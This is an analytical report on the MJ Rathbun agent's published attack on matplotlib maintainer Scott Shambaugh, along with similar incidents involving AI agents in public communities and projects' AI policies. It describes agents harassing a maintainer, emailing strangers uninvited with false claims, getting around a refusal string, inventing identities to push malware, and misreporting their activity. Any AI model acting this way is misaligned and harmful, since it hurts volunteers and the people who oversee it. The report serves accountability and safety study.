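In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, closed the request, and the agent then published a long personal attack on him. The agent probably did this without a specific order from its operator, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because much of it comes from the operator, who is anonymous, or from accounts the operator controlled.

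### A small speed-up

Pull request 31132 addressed a "good first issue" that proposed a faster way for matplotlib to combine lists of numbers using NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. For example, matplotlib might need to turn the horizontal positions 1, 2 and 3 and the vertical positions 4, 5 and 6 into a table with one point in each row. NumPy's `column_stack` function builds the table by interleaving the numbers in memory, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Its `vstack` function copies each list in one piece, which is faster, and NumPy can then treat the rows as columns to produce the same table.

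The agent kept a blog about its work. One post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the operation at 20.63 microseconds before the change and 13.18 after. That is the 36% speed-up the agent claimed, a saving of about seven microseconds each time the operation runs.

According to an earlier post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of `column_stack` across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately because some of those lines joined a table to a single list, which `vstack` can't do. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. *Two Hours of War* mentions only three places in three files, so either the agent cut the change again or one of the posts is wrong.

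The earlier post also contains a faulty lesson from the failure, a rule that the replacement works for two tables as well as for two lists. If one table has the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and the other has the rows 5, 6 and 7, 8, `column_stack` gives a first row of 1, 2, 5, 6, while the agent's replacement gives 1, 3, 5, 7. The mistake may never have reached the submitted code, but a reviewer would have had to check each replacement for it.

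### Why Shambaugh closed it

Shambaugh closed the pull request with a comment that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's rule at the time required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh (2026) explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of low-quality contributions, which made it harder for the maintainers to keep up with reviews. The rule was meant to limit that burden on volunteers.

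He also wanted to keep the issue for a beginner. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened* (Shambaugh, 2026), he explained that he had found the speed-up himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks. The agent therefore did only the part he had left for a beginner.

The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would also have been annoyed to do a pointless exercise, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the row by rejecting the code on technical grounds. That is a fair criticism of the issue, but the maintainers reached their technical conclusion only in further discussion. Another reader pointed out that a beginner could at least have learned from the feedback. This pull request is a poor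 test of the wider dispute over whether projects should judge code without regard to who sent it, because the maintainers did not want the code in the end.

### The attack

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI agents. It claimed that the pull request had made him wonder what he was worth if a machine could do his work, and that he had closed it out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom".

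The post also called him a hypocrite. The agent had found at least seven merged pull requests in which Shambaugh made matplotlib faster, including one with a 25% speed-up, and asked why the project had accepted his 25% and refused the agent's 36%. The comparison is weak because the value of a speed-up also depends on how long the operation takes and how often it runs. Shambaugh could also explain his own code to other maintainers, as the rule required.

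*Two Hours of War* lists some of the commands behind the attack. One fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, another searched for everything he had submitted to matplotlib, and a third published the finished post. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. The first link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. According to Shambaugh, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

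Under the heading "What I Learned", Rathbun included the lines "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Rathbun's plans included watching whether Shambaugh backed down and documenting later incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

The agent said that everything from the pull request to the public fight happened within two hours, but GitHub's record of the account's activity is better evidence of the timing. Shambaugh (2026), in *Forensics and More Fallout*, used that record to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. It opened the pull request during the same period, so at most eight hours passed between the pull request and the attack. Two hours isn't impossible, but the failed tests, the rewritten code, the closure and the research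 would all have had to happen in that time. A language model has no clock of its own and can easily misstate how long something took.

### The reaction, and a withdrawn news article

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban. He held off because the situation was new, and told the agent that the right way to disagree was to ask for an explanation. The agent published an apology before the 59 hours were over, but the attack stayed online. In the following days, the agent kept sending code to other projects and writing about it on its blog.

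Shambaugh estimated, without counting systematically, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. This mostly happened where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog instead of reading his account or the GitHub discussion. People who read only the attack plausibly found it persuasive, since checking its claims took much longer than reading it.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh's blog. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, and Shambaugh guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations, which it made up when it couldn't open the page. Ars withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Its notice that the story "did not meet our standards" could suggest that the attack itself had never happened.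 Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction.

Even so, he thought Ars had shown how accountability should work. Its readers knew whom to blame, and the site had a reputation to protect. By contrast, nobody had yet claimed to be Rathbun's operator.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward about six days after the attack, in an anonymous statement on the agent's website. *The Operator Came Forward* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes much of it. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent's main instructions were to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests.

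The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own software) and had its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but didn't limit what the agent could publish. The operator also switched between several AI models from different providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider checking for harmful behaviour would have seen only part of the agent's activity.

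Most of the work ran on scheduled tasks, which the operator told the agent to create and manage for itself. These tasks prompted the agent to check GitHub for mentions of its account, look for new projects, write code, open pull requests and respond to issues. The operator also told it to build a website and to blog there often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read about what the agent was doing instead of receiving messages.

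The agent's job already included blogging about its encounters on GitHub, so nobody had to tell it to start a blog to attack Shambaugh. Its instructions covered a post about a closed pull request, even if they didn't cover a personal attack.

The agent sometimes reported a comment or mention to the operator. The operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and sent other messages that were just as short, such as "respond how you want" or "any blog updates?". After the agent reported the angry reaction at matplotlib, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional".

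The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. As Shambaugh quotes the statement, one of the denials is missing the word "not" and reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest this is almost certainly a slip, but whether the operator told the agent what to say is the point in dispute.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh, who had already described the harm in three posts, called the apology half-hearted. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

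### The personality file

The statement included the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw puts this file into every prompt, as Bau Lab describes, so the prompt with Shambaugh's comment would also have included whatever the file contained that night.

Before the file became public, Shambaugh had suggested that even OpenClaw's standard personality might lead to an attack. An agent told to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated could treat a rejection as an attack on its purpose and respond with an indignant post. The real file was more combative than that. Many of its lines resemble OpenClaw's standard file or a separate OpenClaw guide to writing a livelier one:

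| Line in Rathbun's file | Closest line in OpenClaw's documents |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone" (standard file) |
| "Have strong opinions", "Commit to a take" | "Have opinions" (standard file), "have a take" (guide) |
| "Brevity is mandatory" | "stay concise unless depth is actually useful" (guide) |
| "Call things out" | "call out bad ideas early" (guide) |
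| "Be funny" | "be funny when it fits" (guide) |
| "Don't stand down" | No close match |
| "Champion Free Speech" | No close match |

The two lines without a match are among the most likely to have mattered. "Don't stand down" continues with an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. A model with that text in its prompt could easily treat a routine closure as bullying. The line about free speech might then have made a public post seem like the right reply, and the line about being a programming god would make the model less likely to accept the rejection.

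The file also contained an instruction that should have prevented the attack. Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file didn't include an instruction to ask before acting in public, although at least one copy of OpenClaw's standard file does. If Rathbun's file started from that version, someone or something removed the instruction.

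Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It used none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and it contained no instruction to harm anyone. That makes the case more worrying, since plenty of operators might write something similar for fun. But nobody can tell from a single attack which line caused it, or whether any did. Finding out would require running the same situation many times with different lines removed, and on several models, because the operator kept switching between them.

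### Who wrote the file?

OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality file, so the agent may have written some of the lines in it. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent had also spent some time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

Shambaugh noticed two styles in the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the one that misspells "amendment". Others sound like a language model, which he took as a sign of self-editing. These polished lines also resemble OpenClaw's guide, so the operator could instead have copied common advice or asked the agent to apply it. The guide is undated and may be newer than Rathbun's file, but its advice could have circulated earlier.

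The punctuation is weak evidence that a person wrote "Don't stand down", one of the most combative lines in the agent's personality file. Shambaugh had noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones, and concluded that the operator had probably written the statement in a word processor. In the copy of the personality file that he published, the apostrophes are curly only in the "Don't stand down" passage. By the same reasoning, that passage came from a different source than the rest of the file, perhaps from a person typing on a phone or pasting text. But copying can change punctuation, and some models produce curly apostrophes too.

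There is little evidence of how much such agents usually rewrite themselves. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, another OpenClaw user found that the agent had left most of its standard personality file unchanged and added a short section on what it had learned. One agent can't establish what is normal, and Rathbun worked with less supervision, but the example is a reason not to assume that an OpenClaw agent left to itself will soon give itself a new personality.

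### Shambaugh's three explanations

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Round-the-clock activity, fast research, AI writing style, the personality file, the apology, the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous and unverifiable operator, no full logs, the ability to send messages throughout, six days of silence |
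| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type, and signs that many supposed agents on Moltbook were people |

He divided the 75% into two possibilities without giving them separate odds. Either the operator had written the combative file more or less as published, or the file had gradually changed as the agent edited it. He thought the truth was probably a mixture, with the operator adding several lines, the agent changing others, and nobody watching closely.

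The evidence against a human impostor is strong. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, and Shambaugh thought the research behind them was too fast for a person working by hand. He took the possibility of an impostor seriously partly because an early study from Tsinghua University had estimated that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook. But pretending to be an agent in a few posts is much easier than keeping up a coding account for more than two days without a break.

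### Did the operator order it?

The 59 hours are much weaker evidence of whether the operator gave an order. Scheduled tasks would have kept the agent busy day and night anyway, so the activity record could look exactly the same if the operator had sent a one-line message that night telling it to retaliate. Shambaugh called the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern shows that software was carrying out the actions, but not who chose the target.

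The writing style also doesn't show whether the agent acted on its own. The attack uses bold text, short lead-in questions and paragraphs of similar length, which suggests that a model wrote it. The operator's statement is misspelt and rambling, which suggests that a person wrote it. But the model may have written the attack because the operator asked for it.

Shambaugh considers an autonomous attack almost four times as likely as an ordered one, so other evidence has to account for the difference. Some of it does point towards autonomy. The operator had little reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor speed-up would become famous. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the aim had been to provoke people. The operator also eventually came forward, when staying silent would have been easier.

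Each of these points has another possible explanation. An operator who had ordered the attack might have been alarmed by the reaction and told the agent to apologise. Coming forward anonymously carried little risk and let the operator give a flattering version of events. Shambaugh also mentions a possible financial motive. One or two hours after the story became popular on Hacker News, someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency that buyers could drive up the price of and then sell off. He thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely to be responsible for the coin.

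Two other items on his list deserve less weight than he gives them. One is that the agent's and operator's copies of the personality file match, apart from several lines missing from the end of the agent's copy. Both copies appeared on a website that the operator could edit, so one can't confirm the other.

He also cites GitHub comments in which the agent said its operator corrected it only after the incident. When he first reported this, in *Forensics and More Fallout*, he called the statement confused and warned against relying on it, because the agent had also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance. By then, according to a reader of his blog, strangers had also filled the agent's repositories with attempts to redirect it and with text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue.

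Sceptics mainly object that nobody outside has seen what the agent received before it wrote the attack. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's account, and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that no one can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right, because GitHub's records show what the account did there but not the operator's messages. Full logs from the agent's machine would help a great deal, though an anonymous operator could edit them before handing them over. The model providers may have kept some of the exchanges, but each would have only those sent to its own models.

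A reader of Shambaugh's blog had a different reason to doubt that the agent had acted on its own. She thought the attack was too unlike the agent's usual tone and concerns, and suspected that an operator was playing a role through it and had taken the rejection personally. The tone may have changed, but the agent had mainly worked on code until then, and Shambaugh's rejection gave the model a new subject because it was also about the agent itself. Her theory fits the known facts about as well as other theories in which the operator ordered the attack, and nobody can test it without the messages.

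On the available evidence, the agent most likely attacked without being specifically ordered to. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% is a reasonable judgement, not a calculation. He had already written on 12 February, before most of this evidence existed, that there was probably no human telling the agent to do it. Someone who disbelieved everything the operator said could reasonably put the odds closer to even.

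The line between an autonomous attack and an ordered one is also blurred. If the agent had reported the closure that night and the operator had sent the usual "you respond, dont ask me", the operator would not have chosen an attack or known about it, but would have declined to decide how the agent should respond. The operator's own account makes this scenario easy to imagine, and the scenario falls somewhere between Shambaugh's first two explanations.

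### Does it matter who decided?

Shambaugh has argued throughout that it makes little difference whether the agent acted on its own. In *The Operator Came Forward*, he wrote that "the exact scenario doesn't matter", because either way the case shows that personalised harassment is now cheap to produce, hard to trace and effective. If a person ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people, and if the agent chose it, software attacked a human who got in its way.

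He is right from the victim's side. Either way, the same 1,100 words would have appeared under his name, and he would have spent the same hours writing a reply. An employer's chatbot that later found the attack could not have determined whether an operator had asked for it. Shambaugh considered himself unusually well prepared, because he knew how these agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. Someone without that knowledge might have thought an obsessive stranger was after them, whether the agent or its operator had decided to attack.

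The argument fails for blame. An operator who ordered the attack meant to harm a particular person, while one who ignored the agent was careless about what it might do to anyone. A reader using the name ag raised this objection to Shambaugh's second post, arguing that if nobody asks how much a human was involved, people can pass off deliberate bad behaviour as an innocent software error. An operator who had ordered this attack would have had good reason to publish a denial like the one that appeared.

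Whether the agent acted on its own also affects which precautions would work. If it did, requiring the operator to approve each public post might have stopped the attack, since the operator would at least have had to look at it. But that requirement wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the attack published.

Whether the agent acted on its own also affects what the case shows about AI. Shambaugh opens each of his posts with a summary stating that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, although he puts the probability of that at 75%. He calls this misaligned AI behaviour in the wild. Misalignment here means that a system pursues aims its operator didn't intend. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is instead one of a person misusing a tool that should have refused.

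### The comparison with Anthropic's blackmail tests

Shambaugh compares the attack to tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. He says the AI models in those tests resisted being switched off by threatening to reveal people's affairs, leaking secrets and taking lethal action. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. Shambaugh argues that the threat is no longer theoretical, since an AI has now tried to bully its way into widely used software by attacking a maintainer's reputation.

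In both cases, a system working towards a goal met a person who stood in the way and used information about that person against them. But the attack on Shambaugh was closer to a public shaming intended to change a decision. It was not blackmail, because a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret unless the victim complies, and Rathbun had nothing left to withhold. It published at once and relied mainly on Shambaugh's public record of contributions.

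Rathbun also had less at stake than the models in the tests, which faced being shut down. It had only had one small pull request rejected and could have moved on to the next project. In that respect, the matplotlib case is more troubling than the tests, because a minor rejection set off the attack and nobody had designed the situation to provoke one.

The tests are much better evidence of what causes such behaviour, because researchers know what they told the model and can rerun the scenario with changes. At matplotlib, the operator's messages from that night are missing, and nobody knows which model wrote the attack. The case shows that an agent on the open internet can research, write and publish a personal attack, but not how often an agent would choose to do so without being asked.

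## What other agents have acted uninvited in public communities?

The matplotlib attack is one of several cases in which agents have approached strangers or joined a public project uninvited. In December 2025, agents in an experiment called AI Village sent hundreds of thank-you emails, some of them to famous programmers who did not want them. An agent called Kai Gritun offered its services to an open-source maintainer in February 2026, and a month later Wikipedia's editors blocked an agent that had been writing articles. None of the three is known to have published anything like the attack on Shambaugh, though the Wikipedia agent accused an editor of harassment. Later in 2026, agents run by a government institute and, apparently, by OpenAI did more serious things, including trying to get malware into a real open-source project.

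### The thank-you emails from AI Village

The non-profit Sage started AI Village in April 2025 to see how AI models handle long, open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, email account and GitHub account, and usually gets a new goal every week. On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, asked the ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

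The agents mostly ignored that condition. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary that an AI model wrote for the project's website, the agents carefully checked that each email had been sent and, if it had, counted it as an act. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed positive reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

Claude Opus 4.5 took on the job of thanking open-source maintainers, and it emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on computers. Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). GitHub lets people hide their email address on their profile, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email address. The agent found Pike's address this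 way, and six minutes later it had written and sent the email. It then confirmed that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59 and began considering whom to thank next.

The email ended with a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system, and it named AI Village. Pike responded on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet, so a more careful email would probably not have pleased him either. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* is sympathetic to him but notes that he designed an early system of this type himself, a program that posted remixed text from other people's posts to online discussion groups more than four decades ago. It used the name "Mark V. Shaney", and many readers took it for a person.

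Two other programmers complained directly. Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

The agents probably read the complaints after the emails had stopped, because an agent's message about them mentions Binksmith's "new policy", which he announced the day after Christmas. The AI-written summary instead dates Abramov's complaint to 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean Opus read it half an hour before emailing Pike.

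### What AI Village changed

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They started preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes after the first rule he also banned pull requests and comments on GitHub. The agents had been sending emails for four days, but Binksmith set the first rule less than a day after the email to Pike.

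The organisers could have acted sooner. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how the project's Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks that autumn. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained false claims. For example, the charity Heifer International had turned down a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits, but in later emails to other charities the agents presented Heifer as having validated it.

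Willison thought the real problem was that agents were emailing strangers without a person reviewing the messages first, and that the article missed this by concentrating on the errors. Binksmith replied that the organisers "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", though he thought the emails had wasted very little time.

The new rule was only an instruction in the agents' prompts. Willison first thought the organisers should have cut off the email accounts, then realised that an agent with a whole computer could open a free account somewhere else. The project has since added an approval step, which Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text to the organisers. They approve the request only if the message would have substantial value for the recipient,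 because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval.

This is close to what Willison had asked for, and much better than letting the agent decide. It still depends on the agent obeying, because the software tells an agent not to send a rejected message but doesn't seem to stop it from doing so.

It is unclear whether Pike, Abramov or van Rossum found any of this satisfactory. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, called Binksmith's first response "breezy" and mocked his view that it was valuable to watch the agents pursue open-ended goals. In May 2026, Willison (2026) brought up the emails again when he criticised another experiment. In that one, an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes and gave the police a poor diagram that they had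 to send back. He considered this far worse than an unwanted thank-you note, and repeated that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

### Kai Gritun's offer of help

Nolan Lawson works for the security company Socket and maintains PouchDB, a JavaScript database. In February 2026, he received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent that could "actually write and ship code, not just chat". It claimed at least six merged pull requests to OpenClaw and was looking for important projects to contribute to, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

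The offer of help was harmless in itself, and Lawson could ignore it, but Socket worried about what might come later. It called the agent's activity "reputation farming" and warned that agents able to send huge numbers of pull requests could prepare the way for supply chain attacks, in which someone harms a program's users by tampering with software the program depends on. Maintainers tend to check a stranger's code more carefully than code from someone whose work they have accepted before. A person might need months to earn that trust, but an agent can send small, correct fixes to many projects at once.

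Nothing in the email suggests that Kai Gritun had any such plan. The account may have been an experiment or an attempt to find paid work, and it is unclear what its operator had told the agent. The agent was open with Lawson about being an AI, but a maintainer who saw only a pull request from the account would not have had the email to go by.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, told his personal agent to contribute to Wikipedia articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw and used Claude. Under the name TomWikiAssist, it wrote articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and nobody reviewed its edits before they went live. In a later blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026),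 the agent wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction and it had chosen the articles.

English Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before they edit. The agent hadn't applied, and later said this was because the process was slow. On 6 March 2026, volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated. The agent then admitted it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude and make it stop. The agent fell silent, and another editor blocked the account. By this account, the agent had been editing for a few days at most, but it claimed on its blog that it had been editing for weeks.

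Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's behaviour. A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent used that page to ask what the agent's purpose had been. The agent gave a long answer that included its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent wrote a formal complaint about that editor's conduct. It objected to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and described the string as harassment. It also treated questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had just named him. Because it couldn't file the complaint in the proper place, it asked uninvolved editors to file it. An administrator removed its access to the talk page.

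The agent moved to its blog and Moltbook. In the post *The Interrogation*, it accepts the block as fair but complains that editors asked about the agent instead of its edits. The post doesn't mention the agent's complaint against the editor. It is much milder than the attack on Shambaugh. One reason may be a rule on the blog's front page, *Tom’s Notes* (tom-assistant), that every post must wait at least 24 to 48 hours before publication to prevent hasty reactions. The rule doesn't require Jacobs or anyone else to read the draft.

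It is also unclear how far the blog posts were the agent's idea. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs said he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. Gizmodo concludes that the agent was performing at its owner's request, which goes further than Jacobs's words. But if he did suggest the posts, they are weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

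Jacobs said he started the project because Wikipedia was missing important material and he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected both to the string and to the editors' attempts to find out who he was. One editor searched the project's history on GitHub and found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string, which might be why the second one failed. The agent could have made the change itself, since it also published advice on Moltbook about getting around such strings. AI Village restricted its agents in response to complaints, whereas the Wikipedia agent or its operator apparently made that agent harder to stop.

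The agent's edits did little damage, and its articles cited sources. The dispute took up far more of the volunteers' time than the edits did. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor quoted in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), was more worried about scale, because an agent can run "24 hours per day" and disrupt far more than a human editor could.

Editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on 19 March. The account had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It also used residential proxies, which make traffic look as though it comes from ordinary homes. When editors confronted the account, it stopped without arguing, and they blocked it.

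### Later cases involving malware

On 11 May 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the main site for sharing Ruby code. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, published four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded that internal OpenAI agents had written the packages while doing tasks that involved looking things up on the web. This is an inference, because the researchers had only the public packages and couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. The agents tried to steal users' API keys, the codes that let a program act on a user's behalf, through a flaw that was unknown at the time. The researchers don't know whether the agents succeeded. The agents also got a related documentation site to run their code.

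The case most like the one at matplotlib came from a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model opened a malicious pull request to a real project and invented several identities to help persuade a maintainer to merge it. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent also planted instructions for other people's coding agents to find. When a maintainer posted a warning, the agent replied, "I don’t think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

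The Mythos agent and Rathbun each pressured a volunteer whose approval they needed to get code merged. Rathbun was open about being an AI and wanted the project to accept a harmless speed-up, while the Mythos agent used fake identities and was trying to spread malware. The institute disclosed on 4 August that agents in the evaluation had taken 19 actions on the live internet that it had not authorised. The Mythos case is stronger evidence than the matplotlib case that an agent can choose such tactics itself, because the organisation running the test, unlike an anonymous operator, is known and has described what its agents did.

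In October, Willison (2026) noted that "rogue" OpenAI agents had been active on Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the agent was told | Did it say it was an AI? | Operator | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, December 2025 | Do as many acts of kindness as possible | Yes, in the email to Pike | Sage | Sage, after four days |
| Kai Gritun, February 2026 | Unclear | Yes, in the email to Lawson | Unclear | Unclear |
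| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Contribute to articles it found interesting | Only after volunteers flagged it | Bryan Jacobs | Wikipedia editors, within days or weeks |
| HermeneuticMind, March 2026 | Unclear | Apparently not | Unclear | Wikipedia editors |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Probably web look-up tasks | Unclear | Probably OpenAI | Unclear |
| Mythos 5 test, disclosed August 2026 | Take part in a cybersecurity test | No, it used false identities | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear |

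Like the matplotlib operator, AI Village and Jacobs gave broad, well-meant instructions and let the agent choose whom it would affect. AI Village at least told its agents to find out whether people appreciated the result, but they could do that only after an email had taken up the recipient's time.

Disclosure did little to make the agents welcome. Pike was furious at an email that was clearly labelled as coming from an AI, and TomWikiAssist's admission that it was an AI agent led to a block. An operator who mainly wants an agent to keep working therefore has a reason to hide this, much as curl's bug reporters stopped admitting that they used AI. But disclosure did make it easier to complain to the right person. The email to Pike named the project behind it, and the project's organisers changed their rules within a day. The anonymous operator of the matplotlib agent took six days to come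 forward.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that agents sometimes impose on strangers, argue with people who turn them away and, in at least one test, deceive them. It's unclear how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents are active in public communities or how many behave well.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Pike and van Rossum are famous, so their complaints spread quickly, while a less well-known maintainer who got the same email may just have deleted it. Agents that don't announce themselves are harder to count, and editors could only suspect that HermeneuticMind was an agent. Some cases are therefore probably missing, but strange behaviour may be overrepresented, because it makes a better news story than an agent that fixes a bug and leaves.

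The cases may also influence each other. The Wikipedia agent's blog lists a post about the matplotlib agent, and the blog's oldest entry is titled "What Would I Do If Someone Rejected My PR For Being AI?" An agent may imitate behavior that it or its operator has read about in an earlier dispute, so similar incidents don't necessarily show that agents tend to behave this way on their own.

There may not yet be a systematic record of such incidents. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

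## What limits have projects and platforms set, and do they work?

Projects have written rules for AI contributions, and platforms have added settings that control who can send what. Nobody has properly measured whether either reduces bad contributions, but the way each limit works shows which senders it could stop. An unattended agent that ignores rules or returns under a new name is the hardest to stop. The limits also affect honest newcomers, who can look much like such an agent.

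### What the written policies require

Most popular projects have no written AI policy. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but …*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found a policy in 245 of them, about one in eight. They searched contributing guides, dedicated policy files and instruction files for coding agents, so they could have missed rules that a project keeps on its website. They then added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 policies by hand:

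| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code | 67% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 49% |
| Makes the human contributor responsible | 43% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 28% |
| Forbids AI in code | 15% |
| Forbids AI in issues, bug reports or security reports | 15% |

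An earlier study by the same researchers found that 78% of 118 policies were permissive, and they see no sign of a move towards restriction. The two samples aren't quite comparable, though, because the newer one includes rules from instruction files for coding agents, which a project usually has only if its own developers use agents.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against AI slop in the policies. Closing bad pull requests with little or no review made up 48.4% of these measures, banning the sender 20.8%, and banning autonomous agents 13.8% (26 measures). If each of those 26 came from a different policy, about 9% of the policies explicitly ban autonomous agents. An unattended agent would break many more, because two-thirds of the policies require a person to understand, test or review the work.

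Some projects explicitly ban agents that act without human supervision. The policy of attrs, a Python library, reads "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". Treude and Baltes report that LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans "agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval".

Some policies include instructions for the agents themselves. DSPy, a library for building AI programs, has the line "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs." The contributing guide for llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on ordinary computers, tells any agent without human oversight to stop and to change its memory or configuration so that it no longer targets the project. This is clever because an OpenClaw agent that added the instruction to its long-term notes might stay away for good.

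A file asking agents to leave a project works only if the agent reads it, and punkpeye's experiment with robot emoji suggests that only some agents do. The agent must also follow a stranger's instruction over its operator's. OpenClaw's weak separation between the two makes this more likely, so fixing that weakness may make its agents more likely to ignore a project's request to leave.

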